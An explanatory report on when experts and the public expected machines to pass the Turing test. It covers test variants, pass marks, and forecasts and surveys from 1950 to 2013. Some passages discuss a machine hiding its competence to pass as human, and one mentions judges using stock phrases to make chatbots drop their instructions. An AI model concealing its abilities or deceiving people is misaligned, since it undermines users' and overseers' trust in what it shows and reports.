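# When experts and the public expected machines to pass the Turing test, and whether GPT-2 changed their minds in 2019

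## What people were forecasting: the Turing test and its versions

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both hidden, and tries to tell which is the machine. Since the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, researchers, gamblers, forecasters and the public have been guessing when a machine would pass it.

This report covers when experts and the public expected machines to pass the Turing test, and whether they moved their forecasts earlier after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in 2019. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of a text. By repeatedly adding its prediction to the end of the text and predicting again, it can write a paragraph or hold up one side of a conversation.

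Neither question has a single answer, because people have used the name "Turing test" for quite different events. Turing himself made predictions about two versions. In 1950 he gave computers about fifty years to do well against an average judge in a five-minute test, and in 1952 he said a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. These predictions need not conflict, since the second test is much harder. Similarly, forecasters who name 2030 and 2070 may agree entirely about the technology and disagree only about what counts as passing.

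### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game played by three people, without a computer. An interrogator has to work out which of two hidden players, known only as X and Y, is the man and which is the woman. The interrogator questions them both, and their answers are typewritten so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth.

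Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

Some scholars read the swap literally, so that the machine pretends to be a woman. The usual reading is that the machine pretends to be a human being of either sex, while a real human helps the judge. In a 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, Jack Copeland supports the usual reading with a later passage of the paper in which a man plays B, and with Turing's remark in 1952 that the machine has to pretend to be a man. Copeland also thinks the man–woman game is still needed after the swap, because it sets the score that the machine has to match.

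Turing didn't specify the length of the game or the number of games, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that Turing was writing a thought experiment rather than contest rules, and that he deliberately varied the set-up to answer particular critics. The five minutes and 70 per cent that many people quote as the rules come from one sentence in which Turing forecast how well computers would be doing by about 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* stresses that this forecast is separate from the test, whose length and pass rate anyone can adjust. Anyone forecasting "the Turing test" therefore had to supply most of the rules, and many forecasters never said which ones they had in mind.

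### What makes a test easy or hard

The most obvious part of the test to adjust is its length. When the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute games for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the median game had only eight messages. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, and their judges spent a median of 12 minutes deciding between a machine and a human, and about 24 minutes deciding between a man and a woman. More time seems likely to help judges, who can return to earlier answers and look for contradictions, but longer games in that experiment did not produce measurably better verdicts. However, the judges chose when to stop, so some games may have run long because they were difficult.

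Turing wanted an "average" interrogator, and said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) notes that this makes the test somewhat easier for the machine. According to Gonçalves, Turing chose such judges because he expected experts to dismiss a machine's intelligence once they understood how it worked, and because he wanted a pass to mark a change in what the public thought of machines.

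It is unclear whether expertise helps judges. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online game and found that judges who knew more about language models or had played more rounds were more accurate. In their 2025 experiments with students and paid online participants, knowledge of language models had no consistent effect.

How judges use their time may matter more than what they know. They made small talk in 61% of the 2025 games, asking about the other party's day or job, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges were the few who typed something bizarre to see the response, or who used stock phrases for making a chatbot abandon its instructions. The same machine would have much more trouble fooling a panel that had practised these methods and meant to use them. Turing's 1952 rules allow this, since the judge may say anything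 and the machine may use any trick in reply.

Versions of the test also differ in whether a human takes it alongside the machine. The 1950 game has three players, and the judge talks to both candidates before choosing. In the radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), Turing instead described a jury that questions one hidden player at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. Jones and Bergen give two reasons for thinking the three-player game is harder for the machine. The judge can compare the machine with a real person rather than with a vague idea of how people talk. The judge also knows that exactly one candidate is human, whereas a judge in a two-player game can be trusting enough to call everybody human or suspicious enough to call everybody a machine. Turing worried that jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time.

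Most forecasts combine these choices in roughly one of two ways. The *short test* lasts about five minutes and uses ordinary judges, much like the test in Turing's 1950 forecast. The *long adversarial test* lasts for hours and uses informed judges who try hard to expose the machine, as in the 2002 wager between the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A machine could pass the short test years before it passed the long one.

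### Pass marks

Versions of the Turing test differ in how often the machine must fool the judges. Turing forecast that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of answering correctly, so the machine would fool the judge at least 30% of the time. In *What Next?*, the computer scientist Gray (1999) made that 30% the pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues object that a forecast of progress is not a criterion for success, and the 1950 text supports them. Many experimenters instead use 50%, the point at which judges do no better than chance. Kapor and Kurzweil required the machine to fool two judges out of three.

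If a machine has a 40% chance of fooling any one judge in a three-player game, its success rate over a few hundred games would be well above the 30% mark and well below the 50% mark. If it instead had to fool at least two of three judges who decide independently, it would win about 35% of contests. It has a 28.8% chance of fooling exactly two judges (3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6) and a 6.4% chance of fooling all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

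| Chance of fooling one judge | 30% mark, many games | 50% mark, many games | Chance of fooling at least two of three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | fails | fails | 10% |
| 30% | borderline | fails | 22% |
| 40% | passes | fails | 35% |
| 50% | passes | borderline | 50% |
| 70% | passes | passes | 78% |

Two out of three is the highest of these thresholds as a proportion, but with only three judges, the result depends heavily on luck. A poor machine that fools one judge in five has a one-in-ten chance of winning, while a machine that fools 70% of judges loses more than one contest in five. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that decent evidence of passing requires a reasonably large number of trials.

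The 50% mark means different things in the two designs. In a three-player game, a perfect impersonator would score 50%, because the judge would have to guess which player was human. In a two-player game, it would score whatever real humans score, which was 66% in the 2023 game. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a similar figure of 67%. So a machine that scores 50% in a two-player game has confused its judges but does not yet match a person.

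Copeland's reading would replace all of these numbers with the result of the man–woman game. Gray wrote, without giving a source, that in practice the judge gets that game right about 70% of the time. When Temtsin and colleagues ran it, the judges were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. If that result holds up in larger samples, Turing's original comparison sets a mark near 50%, well above the 30% that many people have taken from his paper.

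### The Turing test and high-level machine intelligence

Surveys of experts have asked about the Turing test less often than about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most or all human work at least as well as people can. Some definitions cover most professions, and others cover every task. A machine could pass the Turing test without reaching HLMI, or reach HLMI without passing the test, so an HLMI date is not a Turing test date, even for years in which nobody asked about the test.

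A machine might pass for human in conversation while being unable to do most jobs. When judges in Jones and Bergen's 2025 games explained their verdicts, they mostly cited style (27% of reasons) and the flow of the exchange (23%), and much less often knowledge or reasoning. The same models did much better when the researchers told them to play a slangy, introverted young person, though that instruction doesn't make a model more capable of doing a job. Some judges correctly identified the human because that person didn't know something "any AI should know", so a machine taking the test has to hide part of its competence.

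Conversely, a machine might do every job well and still fail the test. Turing recognized this problem in 1950, noting that a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Likewise, a very able machine could be too fast or too strange to pass for a person. It might also refuse to lie, so the judge could identify it by asking whether it is a machine.

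The gap between the two narrows as the test gets harder. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and an informed judge with several hours can explore many of them, which isn't possible in five minutes of small talk. Even a long test excludes physical work, because Turing designed the game to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones.

Someone who expects HLMI by 2060 probably thinks that such a machine could also learn to impersonate a person, and so would expect a machine to pass the Turing test by 2060 or earlier. We can't tell from the HLMI date how much earlier. Nor can we tell from a change in someone's HLMI forecast how their Turing test forecast changed. A program that suddenly writes fluent prose is good evidence about whether machines will soon manage typed conversation, but rather poor evidence about whether they will soon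 manage plumbing. After seeing one, a sensible person might move their Turing test date a decade earlier and leave their HLMI date unchanged.

### 50% dates and medians

Surveys commonly ask respondents for the year by which they think there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. This is their *50% date*. Someone whose 50% date is 2050 also sees a 50% chance that the machine will arrive after 2050 or never.

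Researchers usually summarize a group's answers by putting them in order and reporting the middle one, the *median forecast*. Suppose five respondents' 50% dates are 2030, 2040, 2050, 2100 and "never". The median is 2050. These answers can't be averaged because "never" is not a number, and even without it, the 2100 answer would raise the average.

However, the median can hide large changes in individual forecasts. If the respondent who said 2100 changes their answer to 2060, the median remains 2050, although one person in five has moved by forty years. The median can also move when nobody changes their mind. Suppose the person who said 2050 skips the next survey and is replaced by a newcomer who says 2035. The answers become 2030, 2035, 2040, 2100 and "never", and the median drops to 2040. Two surveys on either side of February 2019 could differ by ten years for that reason alone.

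## Predictions by individual researchers, 1950 to 2018

### Turing's two forecasts

Turing made the first forecast when he proposed the test in 1950. He expected that "in about fifty years' time", or by about 2000, it would be possible to program a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ so that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He left open whether anyone would have done so by then.

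Turing's machine would store 10⁹ binary digits, or about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times as much as the Manchester computer he was using. He based this figure on the brain, whose capacity was estimated at 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, and believed that people use only a very small fraction of that capacity for the higher types of thinking and probably use most of it to remember what they have seen. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ binary digits.

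Turing gave much less support for the date. He thought existing machines were probably fast enough already, so most of the remaining work was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that about sixty people working at that rate could finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. The arithmetic is right (60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits is about 1.1 billion), but he took the fifty years as given and solved for the number of people. He also preferred a different method, which was to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then teach it. He guessed that the teaching would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

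Some historians doubt that Turing meant the numbers seriously. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, notes that two sentences later Turing made a second forecast, that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves takes the 30% error rate to be a round-number way of expressing that change in how people talk. Turing's friend Robin Gandy also remembered Turing's paper as propaganda, written quickly and read aloud with giggles. But Turing did say that the forecast could be checked by waiting for the end of the century and doing the experiment, so it seems fairest to treat it as a real forecast with a rather arbitrary date.

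Turing gave his other date in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The BBC broadcast it on 14 and 23 January 1952. Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed a test with no questions barred, which meant 2052 at the earliest. According to Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum, the speakers were reading from scripts, and Turing had revised his part more than the others had, so the figure was probably deliberate.

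Turing may have become more pessimistic in those two years, but the difference between the tests is enough to explain the later date. A machine could get through five minutes with evasive answers and a little luck. In 1952 Turing mentioned no time limit, and a judge who can keep asking about anything will eventually get past the evasions. Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. She is right if passing means holding out against unlimited questions, but he did expect a machine to be able to do well in the short test by then.

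### The early optimists and Dreyfus

Over the next two decades the founders of artificial intelligence made much bolder forecasts, but hardly any concerned conversation. Muehlhauser (2016) found the original texts of many of these forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research and grant-making organisation. The table lists the main ones he found. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were pioneers of the field, and I. J. Good was a mathematician and cryptologist.

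| Year | Forecaster | What would happen | By when | Did it concern conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer is world chess champion; a computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | No |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Only as part of work |
| 1962 | Good | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | No |
| 1967 | Minsky | Researchers have largely solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence | "Within a generation" | Only by implication |
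| 1970 | Good | A machine far surpasses every human intellectual activity | 1994, give or take ten years | Only by implication |
| 1970 | Minsky, as quoted in *Life* magazine | A machine has the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Partly: it could tell jokes and play office politics |

The last forecast comes closest to describing a machine that could pass for a person, but it is also the least trustworthy. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The *Life* reporter, Brad Darrach, had also called Turing "Ronald" and written that a robot could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that at the time he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine was four to four hundred years away. Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's support for that view only back to 1981, so it is unclear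 what date Minsky had in mind in 1970.

Simon's 1960 forecast was about the work machines would be technically capable of doing, and it failed. He didn't expect machines to replace everyone by 1980, and he went on to say that people would keep their advantage in some jobs, including services that depend on dealing with customers face to face.

Between 1962 and 1970, Good pushed his predicted date back by about sixteen years. In 1962 he guessed 1978, sixteen years ahead, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994, twenty-four years ahead.

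In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues wrote the field's founding document, which proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College working on several problems, including how to make machines use language. They hoped for a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, think this hope was reasonable at the time. The organisers had a record of solving hard problems by building simple models and improving them. Computers were already doing mathematics that only very able people could do, and nobody had much reason to suspect that understanding English would be harder.

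In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the field kept repeating a cycle in which an early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties, then disappointment. He thought the difficulties had a common cause. People resolve the ambiguity of human language through context and mental processes they aren't aware of, whereas the programs of the day followed explicit rules. This objection applies directly to the Turing test, because a judge can rely on ambiguity and context in every line.

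Dreyfus was an outsider and rather rude about the field, and its researchers mostly ignored him. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless found that he was often right, and for the right reasons. Muehlhauser reached the same conclusion, though he had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics. Dreyfus was wrong to suggest that digital computers might be close to their limit and that researchers would eventually need another kind of machine. His argument was against one way of programming computers, but he sometimes wrote as if it were against computers themselves. It gave people a good reason to reject the dates predicted in the 1960s, but no way to work out better ones.

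### Kurzweil and Gray in 1999

Unlike the early optimists, Ray Kurzweil named the Turing test in his forecasts. He had founded companies that made machines for reading text and recognising speech, and reviewers thought many predictions in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* had come true. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contained his predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

Kurzweil assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep growing exponentially, as it had for decades. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2020, but he thought another technology would take over. He estimated the speed and memory of the human brain and calculated that a $1,000 personal computer would match them around 2020. The computer would also need the right software, which he thought programmers could develop by using methods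 that learn from examples, such as neural networks, and by scanning real brains to find out how they work. He predicted that by 2029, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of a thousand brains, and machines would routinely pass the Turing test.

The price trend therefore gets Kurzweil only to about 2020. It doesn't cover how long the software will take after that, so the other nine years or so before 2029 depend on his own judgement.

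For 2019, Kurzweil predicted "prevalent reports" of computers passing the test, but he didn't think those tests would be rigorous. People sometimes leave out that qualification and list "machines will pass the Turing test by 2019" among his failed predictions. For 2009 he predicted only interest and speculation. Even in 2029, when he expected machines to pass routinely, he thought people would still argue about whether machine intelligence equaled human intelligence. Like Turing, he put the easier test well before the harder one, and he backed the 2029 date in his 2002 wager with Kapor.

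How much should his record count? Armstrong and colleagues split his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 judgements in all, with these results:

| Verdict | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
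| Impossible to classify | 11% |

That is 42% right if "weakly true" counts, which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive for specific predictions made ten years ahead. But Kurzweil scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147 in reviews he commissioned himself. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of computing trends deserved more trust than his personal judgement, since he didn't seem to learn much from his mistakes. In his Turing test forecast, the last nine years are the part that depends on judgement.

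Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, was more cautious in the same year in his lecture for the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science. After fifty years, Turing's forecast of computer hardware seemed to him "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic", but Turing's forecast of machine intelligence seemed too optimistic. Gray said that chatbots were still a long way from passing and that the software of the day was not on track to pass within ten years, but he expected a machine to pass within fifty. He set the pass mark at 30%, so his forecast was about something close to the short test. He also reported "general pessimism" about artificial intelligence, because researchers had promised breakthroughs and not delivered them.

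Gray made his own version of the hardware argument. He estimated that the brain has at most 10¹⁴ bytes of memory and performs about 100 trillion operations a second, roughly thirty times the power of the biggest computers of 1999 and a million times that of a personal computer. He also said the computing power a dollar could buy had doubled every year since 1985. At that rate, a millionfold gap closes in about twenty years, so by Gray's figures a personal computer would match the brain's computing power in about 2019, almost exactly when Kurzweil expected it.

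Gray doubted that computing power would be enough. If it were, he joked, supercomputers should start showing intelligence "any day now". Since they weren't, he thought researchers were missing something fundamental and would need radically new ideas.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, describe this kind of disagreement as one between grind and insight. Steady effort produces fairly predictable progress, as it did with computer chips, but nobody knows how to predict when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, because mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be proved. An argument from computing trends works only if somebody has shown that the remaining work is grind, and many people who made the argument had not shown this.

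Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 falls in the middle of Gray's range, which runs from about 2009 to 2049. Kurzweil's forecast was much more precise, and it concerned a harder test.

### A collection of 95 dated forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala wanted to know whether forecasts like these had anything in common. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the future of artificial intelligence, had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level artificial intelligence would arrive. Many of the rest gave no date, and some said that machine intelligence was impossible.

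Very few of the 95 forecasters had stated a 50% date, so Armstrong assigned each forecast a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint. If the forecast was a survey, he took the median answer. If the forecast was for AI slightly below or above human level, he left the date unadjusted, since the two cases were about equally common. He interpreted vague phrases such as "within thirty years" as best he could.

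This makes the collection a poor source of Turing test dates, though it is more useful for studying how people choose dates. Some of the 95 forecasters may have been thinking of a conversation, but most were forecasting something closer to HLMI. Armstrong and Sotala also leave out details. They give "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000" as an example of a timeline prediction and credit it to Turing, but omit the five-minute limit and the 70% figure.

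Experts' dates often differed by fifty years, but forecasts of 16 to 25 years ahead were especially common. They made up 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala mention the cynical explanation that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make the subject seem important and far enough away that nobody will hold the prediction against the forecaster during their career.

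The pattern is real, but nearly two-thirds of the forecasts fell outside that range. Armstrong's method may have strengthened it slightly, because he recorded a forecast such as "ten to thirty years" as twenty.

A habit of always predicting "twenty years from now" would greatly affect how changes in forecasts should be interpreted, because the predicted date moves a year later every year even if the forecaster learns nothing. If a group of people with this habit gave the same date in 2016 and in 2019, they would have become more optimistic, since the wait they expected would have shrunk by three years. A group whose date moved three years later wouldn't necessarily have become more pessimistic.

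Another popular theory is the Maes–Garreau law, which the magazine editor Kevin Kelly named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes noticed that colleagues who predicted that people would copy their minds into computers tended to expect it around the time they themselves turned seventy, just in time to save them from death. Kelly's more general version is that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive at the latest date that still falls within their own lifetime.

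Armstrong and Sotala tested this on the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. If the law held, the predicted arrival of AI should fall close to the forecaster's expected death. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years of it, and most of the others were far off. They didn't calculate how many would fall that close by chance, so a weak version of the effect could still exist. But the law doesn't explain most of the dates, so it isn't enough reason to dismiss Kurzweil's forecast as a wish to live forever.

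Experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts. When dates after 2100 are left out, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the dates were scattered, was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala offer the plausible explanation that experts develop good judgment when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, while someone predicting the arrival of human-level AI may wait a whole career to find out.

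The experts may still have known something. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that two groups can have the same spread of answers while one contains more people who are right, and in 2012 nobody could check. But the experts disagreed so much that most of them had to be wrong, so an individual's credentials were not much of a reason to believe their predicted date.

### Who is missing from the collection

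All of this depends on whose forecasts were collected. Armstrong (2012) noted in *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier blog post on the same data, that before the 1990s nobody in the collection had named a date more than fifty years ahead. Early sceptics tended to say that machine intelligence was impossible, which cannot be plotted as a date. A reader of the post argued that people who think AI is coming soon have more reason to write about when it will come, so published forecasts will tend to be earlier than what the field as a whole would predict.

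Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from a collection that had started with the same institute's search, and about 70% of them came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 came from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The searchers had links to the futurists, and their institute owned the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser suggests that they might have found quite different forecasts if they had known more people in machine learning.

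He also thinks the usual history of the field, in which experts constantly promise human-level machines in twenty years, is exaggerated. He acknowledges real over-optimism between 1956 and about 1973, but most early papers gave no timetable. The information theorist Claude Shannon, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth meeting, said in 1961 that tasks such as translating languages might require a different type of computer from any that existed. After about 1973, few experts suggested that they might see human-level machines soon. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, such as choosing the parts for a computer order. The collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all based on extrapolating computer power.

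This is a strong objection to treating the 95 forecasts as the opinion of the field. It weakens Armstrong and Sotala's more modest point less, which is that people who publish dates disagree wildly and have shown no special skill. Finding out what researchers thought when they weren't volunteering predictions required surveys, which were rare. Muehlhauser knew of only one survey of experts before 2005, a poll that the computer scientist Donald Michie reported in 1973.

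## What surveys of experts found before GPT-2

Surveys also have weaknesses. The organisers choose whom to invite, which event to ask about and how to word the question, and many of the people they invite don't reply. Of the expert surveys before February 2019 whose questions are on record, only one asked about the Turing test by name, and it had 21 respondents.

### The RAND panel of 1963–64

RAND produced Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) the year before it published Dreyfus's attack on the field. The study used the Delphi technique, in which experts fill in questionnaires separately instead of debating. After each round, the organisers tell everyone what the group answered and why some people disagreed, and invite them to reconsider. Gordon and Helmer ran four rounds, about two months apart, with six panels on subjects from space travel to the prevention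 of war. They approached about 150 people and 82 took part, 42 of them RAND staff or consultants. An average panel returned only 14 or 15 questionnaires a round.

The automation panel's final list of 25 developments did not include a machine that could hold a conversation. The closest was a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. Gordon and Helmer defined comprehension by behaviour, as Turing had, so the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English. Their graph orders the developments by median predicted date, and the IQ machine comes eighteenth, after grammatical machine translation, automated interpretation of medical symptoms and household robots. An IQ test has fixed questions with known answers, so this forecast is weak evidence of when the panel expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which the judge may ask anything.

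The exercise is more useful as a warning about how wording can affect forecasts. One panel estimated when people would widely use non-narcotic drugs to change their personalities, and its median answer was 2050. After Gordon and Helmer reworded the question and passed on the panel's reasons, the median fell to 2000, then to 1983 a round later, although nobody had invented such a drug in the meantime. The panel's membership had also changed a little. Gordon and Helmer guessed that the sharper wording had brought the answers closer together, but they were less sure why the median had moved.

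### Michie's poll of 1972

Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". They estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to reach "intelligence at adult human level". This was a loose HLMI question that mentioned neither jobs nor conversation.

Michie published the answers only as a graph. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom reported five figures from it as percentages, but the figures add up to 62 and make much more sense as numbers of people.

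| Years from 1972 | Figure in Müller and Bostrom | Share of 62 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% |

If the figures were percentages, 38% of the respondents would be missing, and Michie doesn't mention a gap. Also, no whole number of people out of 67 rounds to 17%. If the figures are counts, they total 62, which would mean that five people skipped the question, and that is unremarkable. Other readers of the graph also seem to have read the figures as counts. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted 63 respondents and put "almost three quarters" of them at fifty years or more, close to the 71% in the table. *Michie Survey*, from AI Impacts, a research group that collects such forecasts, describes the respondents as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

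With the correction, the share of respondents who expected to wait more than fifty years rises from 25% to 40%. The median is still fifty years, which gives a date of 2022.

These answers don't fit the early field's reputation for wild optimism. Grace points out that respondents to most later surveys expected a shorter wait, typically thirty to forty years. This poll offered only about five answers, so some people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Even so, the scientists polled were much more cautious than Simon or Minsky had been a few years earlier, and they outnumbered the people who published forecasts in that period.

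Michie's own article suggests one reason for caution. He called language "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for machine translation. In an example he borrowed from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. A reader knows at once that "they" are the councilmen in the first case and the women in the second, but a machine would need to know something about politics to work it out. Michie thought that making sense of arbitrary texts could require anything their authors knew. Dreyfus had made much the same point about ambiguity in 1965.

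It is less clear how the 67 were chosen. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes them as people attending a lecture series in London, but Michie says only that he based his article on lectures there, and he doesn't say who ran the poll. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) includes a table that seems to show the same answers, and at least one collection of forecasts has counted that table as a separate survey.

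### The Dartmouth vote of 2006

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) next lists a 2005 poll by Bainbridge, in which 26 respondents gave a median date of 2085 for machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The respondents had contributed to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology and related fields, and few of them worked on AI.

A larger vote took place in 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College fifty years after the field's founding meeting there. The audience included all the living participants of the 1956 meeting, many other prominent researchers and some graduate students. They voted on when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The organisers didn't publish the votes, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them.

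| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

So four in five voters didn't expect this before 2056, if ever. But "every other aspect of human intelligence", which the organisers adapted from the 1955 proposal for the original meeting, is a very demanding standard. Someone who thought machines would never grieve or have a sense of humour could vote "never" and still expect excellent chatbots by 2020.

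The audience seemed much less sceptical in another vote on the same day, about the earliest we would understand the brain's "mental steps" well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 89 voters, 44 (49%) said we already did or would within fifty years, and only 19 (21%) said never. One can reconcile the two votes, since building a machine takes longer than understanding how to build it, thought is only a part of intelligence, and fewer people voted on the question about mental steps. Still, 41% chose "never" in one vote and only 21% in the other, so the 41% is a poor measure of how many experts thought machine intelligence was impossible. It is an even poorer measure of what they thought of the Turing test, which none of the published questions mentioned.

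### The one survey about the Turing test

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at a March 2009 conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the project of building a machine with broad abilities like a person's. All but four were doing AI research. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the rest worked for research organisations or companies.

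The surveyed experts estimated dates for four milestones, including passing the Turing test, defined as conversing "well enough to pass as a human". According to Müller and Bostrom, the median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for doing as well as a third-grade schoolchild, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. AI Impacts gives medians of 2020 for a 10% chance of passing the Turing test and 2075 for a 90% chance.

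The question did not specify the length of the conversation or the skill of the judge. Other parts of the questionnaire suggest that the organisers had a hard test in mind. They asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass were built by the military, a company or an open-source project, and four respondents answered more than 60% in all three cases. Respondents would be unlikely to give such high figures for a program that could only manage five minutes of small talk. The 2040 date therefore seems closer to a forecast for the long adversarial test, though some respondents may have imagined only an ordinary chat.

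Respondents disagreed about whether machines would first pass the Turing test or do Nobel-level science. The median estimate for the test was five years earlier, but several people argued for the reverse. One said that a machine taking the test must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought it needed the same intelligence as a Nobel-level machine and also had to fake human irrationality, imperfection and emotion. A respondent added that human minds get bored, wander and think about sex, none of which helps with science. Goertzel and colleagues saw no compelling reason to pay for a machine that disguised its abilities to seem human.

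This argument depends on engineers building the intelligence first and adding the human quirks afterwards. A program that learns by imitating human writing would pick up many of the quirks as it learned, and might sound like a person long before it could do original science. One respondent made a similar point about the schoolchild milestone, saying that progress in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

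The survey had only 21 respondents, so the median is one person's answer. Respondents answered on paper under their own names, and all had chosen to attend a conference about building such machines, which people who think the project is hopeless rarely do. The survey is therefore good evidence that some researchers expected a machine to pass the Turing test around 2040, but weak evidence of what AI researchers in general expected.

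### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom tried to reach a wider range of experts in 2012 and 2013. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level" because researchers had already taken sides over those terms, and instead defined HLMI as a machine able to do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". (One expert wrote back to say that they didn't know what a typical human was.)

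| Group | Invited | Replied | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| Two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 |

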